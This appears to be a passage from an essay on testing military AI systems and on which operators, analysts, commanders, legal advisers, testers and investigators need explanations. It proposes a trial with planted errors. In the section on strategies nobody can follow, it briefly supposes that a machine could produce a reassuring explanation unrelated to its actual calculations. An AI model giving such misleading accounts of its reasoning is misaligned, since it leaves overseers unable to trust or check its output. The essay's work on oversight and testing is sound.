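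The difficulty is how little a test record proves about any particular situation. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can find the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the average failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. But suppose the tests covered five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, three times of day and five enemy countermeasures. That makes 300 combinations with ten tests each, and ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. If the system failed one time in five in fog, in a forest, at dusk and under jamming, it would still have about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten tests of that combination.

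Motley also points out that testing the machine alone does not show how a person and the machine will perform together, and that there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. Testers also have to find out what a system does after it fails. A drone that can't identify its target in bad weather might return home, or it might keep searching indefinitely because the condition for its next step is never met.

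Published scores for language models raise similar doubts. Perry cites research that added typing errors and other ordinary noise to models' inputs. On average, the best models' answers stayed nearly 98 percent similar in meaning, while the worst models' answers stayed 88 percent similar. Those models are now old. The measure is also imprecise for military use, because software that compares texts can rate two orders as very similar when they differ only by the word "not".

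Average failure rates are much less informative when an enemy can exploit the failures. A fault that appears in one case in 10,000 is negligible if cases arrive at random, but an enemy who discovers a paint pattern that triggers it could put that pattern on every vehicle they own.

Explanations don't close this gap for the operator. A radar classifier that fails on new terrain may still produce normal-looking heat maps. The operator would get more use from a warning that the current image is unlike any in the tests, and a rule for what to do next, such as confirming the target with a second sensor. Explanations can show testers where to look. If a heat map suggests that a classifier relies on the terrain, they should test it on different terrain before running another thousand trials on the old terrain.

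### Strategies nobody can follow

Testing is even harder when a machine proposes something new. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to devise strategies that work but make no sense to commanders. Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, compare the problem to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when General Ulysses Grant marched deep into Confederate territory and left his supply lines behind. General William Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and the army captured Vicksburg.

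Hill and Blair's modern example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less people will understand it at first. A commander may then have to choose between following a plan that looks wrong and risking defeat by an enemy who trusts such plans. An explanation might make matters worse, because the machine could generate a reassuring one unrelated to its calculations.

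The examples support a weaker conclusion. Grant's plan was surprising, but Hill and Blair explain it in a few sentences. Go players also came to understand Move 37, which Motley says changed how people think about the game. A commander who doesn't know how a network found a plan can still ask what the plan assumes, what the enemy would have to do for it to fail, and how many troops would be lost if it did. Few military plans are likely to be so strange that nobody can answer those questions.

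The comparison with Go also favors the machine, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could play enormous numbers of practice games. A war plan depends on an enemy whose rules nobody knows. Most plans that look reckless to every experienced officer probably are reckless, although historians remember the exceptions. Bad machine plans can also be hard to spot, as the Air Force found in its battle-management tests.

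Hill and Blair's own remedy is to have several independently built AIs work on the same problem. Artillery crews do something similar when they fire only if separate calculations agree. If the AIs converge, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate. The value of agreement depends on how independent the programs are. Suppose two programs each judge whether a plan is sound, and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases and both are right in 81 percent, so

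chance that an agreed answer is wrong = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 1.2%

If half of each program's errors come from a shared fault, such as the same outdated map, the figure rises to about 6 percent. Military AIs would often draw on the same intelligence databases, so the higher figure may be more realistic for a headquarters.

Requiring the programs to produce the same plan would also filter out plans as original as Move 37. An artillery calculation has one right answer, but a campaign has many good ones, and other programs would not propose the brilliant one. It would be better to have them look for ways to defeat the plan. Hill and Blair also describe how gunners correct their aim after watching where the first shots land. Commanders could similarly start with a step they can reverse and set out beforehand what they expect to see if the plan is working.

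### Six people around one target

None of the four answers suits everyone, because the people around an AI system make different decisions and have different amounts of time. In the table, E marks entries based at least partly on experiments, most of them with civilians, and A marks entries based on argument. The times are rough estimates.

| Person | Decision | Time available | Most useful information | What an explanation adds |
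|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with uncrewed wingmen | Which tasks to hand over and when to take them back | Seconds | What each aircraft will do next and when it tends to fail (A) | Little in flight (E), probably more in the debriefing (A) |
| Targeting analyst | Whether to accept, reject or investigate a nominated target | Seconds to hours | Recent evidence that the analyst is able to judge (A) | Help in catching errors if it can be checked, otherwise mostly reassurance (E) |
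| Commander | Whether to approve a strike or plan | Seconds to days | Independent confirmation, expected civilian harm and open doubts (A) | Assumptions to question (A) |
| Legal adviser | Whether the attack would be lawful | Minutes to days | Evidence about the target and the people near it (A) | Which data the software used and which it lacked (A) |
| Tester | Whether to field the system, and within what limits | Weeks to months | Results for each set of conditions (E) | Faults that average scores hide (E) |
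| Accident investigator | What went wrong and whether to suspend the system | Days to months | Full records and a saved copy of the software (A) | Possible causes to test (A) |

Suppose an uncrewed jet's software labels a truck parked beside a clinic as a mobile radar. The pilot leading the formation needs to know that the jet is about to turn towards the truck and that it will not fire without permission. The main evidence for saying little more is the Minecraft experiment, in which explanations slowed down the fastest builders. Minecraft is very different from air combat, but a pilot has even less attention to spare. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks pilots will have to build trust in these aircraft over time through simulations and exercises. The reasons for the turn can wait until the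 debriefing, where the pilot can use them to predict the jet's next turn.

The analyst has to decide whether the truck is a radar. A reason such as "dish on the roof" is useful because the analyst can zoom in and perhaps see a water tank instead. "Signal matches a known radar" is useful only if the analyst can look up the signal or ask a colleague who can. Experience with the images also matters, since doctors resisted an AI's wrong diagnoses much better than members of the public did.

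By the time the commander sees the target, it may be one line on a list. Knowing how the software recognised the dish would help the commander less than knowing whether a second source agrees and how many people are in the clinic. Carroll is right that commanders must be able to justify what they approve, and they would need these last two facts to do so. In the Israeli experiments, giving officers source data made them less reluctant to act on an AI's information, but nobody measured whether their decisions improved.

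If the software's output is nearly all the evidence for the attack, the legal adviser has to ask what the label is based on. None of the experiments described in earlier sections tested legal advisers, so this claim is based on reasoning alone.

The evidence that explanations help is strongest for testers, and Wood, Perry and Motley largely agree on this. A tester who suspects that the software associates radars with flat roofs can remove the clinic from the image and check whether the label changes. Explanations have exposed classifiers that relied on grass, stray words in messages or sabotaged training data. But testers can still miss faults, since people missed most of an agent's flaws even with the after-action review.

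If the jet destroys a water truck, an investigator must find out why. The Forge observes that in an ordinary operation people can usually trace responsibility to whoever gave an order, carried it out or failed to deliver supplies, and that learned systems make responsibility harder to trace. A reason the software displayed at the time is good evidence of what the analyst read, but only weak evidence of what caused the label. To find the cause, the investigator would have to rerun the same version of the software on the same data and change one thing at a time. If the Pentagon replaces its models every month, that version may no longer exist unless someone has saved it. Perry's comparison with an aircraft's flight recorder is apt, but investigators would need the software itself as well as a record of what it displayed.

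The same person can need different amounts of explanation on the same day. A pilot may not need the AI's reasons during a flight but need them in the debriefing, where, somewhat like a tester, the pilot has an hour to review them and can report a fault.

### A trial with planted errors

An armed force doesn't have to settle this by analogy with dogs or Minecraft. It could give its own operators its own software and find out which display helps them. For a targeting program, the trial might run like this:

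1. Testers collect real outputs from the software, including real mistakes, in cases where they know the right answer.
2. They randomly assign trained analysts to see the software's answer alone, the answer with its confidence, or the answer with its confidence and full reasons.
3. Each analyst works through 80 cases at a normal pace. The software is wrong in eight of them, and the analyst knows only that some errors are present.
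4. Testers record each decision and how long it took. They count wrong advice that analysts accepted separately from right advice that they rejected.

In a trial, the mistakes and the explanations should both come from the software itself. If researchers invent an error and write an explanation for it, the trial will measure how well people understand the researchers' writing instead of the software's explanations. Some cases should involve weather and terrain that are new to the software, and some should include an enemy decoy. A few images should contain targets that the software missed, to test whether any display makes people stop searching for targets themselves.

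Overall accuracy would be a poor way to choose the winner, because it treats a strike on a clinic as equal to a missed radar. Commanders and legal advisers should agree beforehand how much worse one mistake is than the other, and then compare

total cost = c × wrong advice accepted + right advice rejected

In a hypothetical case, analysts shown only the answer accept six of the eight errors and reject two correct labels, while those shown full reasons accept four errors and reject ten correct labels. If the two mistakes are equally bad (c = 1), the weighted totals are 8 and 14, so showing only the answer is better. If accepting an error is five times as bad as rejecting a correct label (c = 5), the totals are 32 and 30, so showing full reasons is slightly better.

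The trial would need more people than many of the experiments had. Suppose analysts with the plain display catch 30 percent of errors and the programme wants a good chance of noticing a rise to 45 percent. The usual formula, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, gives the number of errors that each group must judge:

n ≈ 7.84 × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

At eight errors per person, that is 20 analysts in each group. But an analyst who is careless once tends to be careless again, so the eight judgements are not fully independent, and about 35 per group would be safer. Using about 100 analysts for one working day is a modest expense for a system with tens of thousands of users.

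Testers shouldn't score the displays by how much participants say they trust the software, because people can like a display that doesn't help them, as the Minecraft players did.

The same trial could test Wood's theory. Half the analysts in each group would be new to the software and half would have used it for three months. If familiarity is what matters, the experienced half should catch more errors whatever the display shows. Testers could then install an update and repeat the trial. Any drop in the number of errors the experienced analysts caught would show how much their skill depended on the old version. The repeat trial would also show whether reasons or a list of changes helped them recover it.

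A version for pilots would need to run in a simulator, where testers can make a wingman misbehave without endangering anyone. An exercise could then show whether the results hold in real aircraft. One possible setting is Emerald Flag, where the Air Force was to have a new opportunity to test its uncrewed jets alongside crewed aircraft, according to Trevithick (2026) in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. A single exercise would produce too few failures to compare three displays, so most of the failures counted would have to come from the simulator.

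How much explanation a person needs may well depend on their job. If analysts who see the system's full reasons catch no more errors than those who see only a confidence figure, the programme can remove the reasons from the analysts' screens and keep them for its testers.
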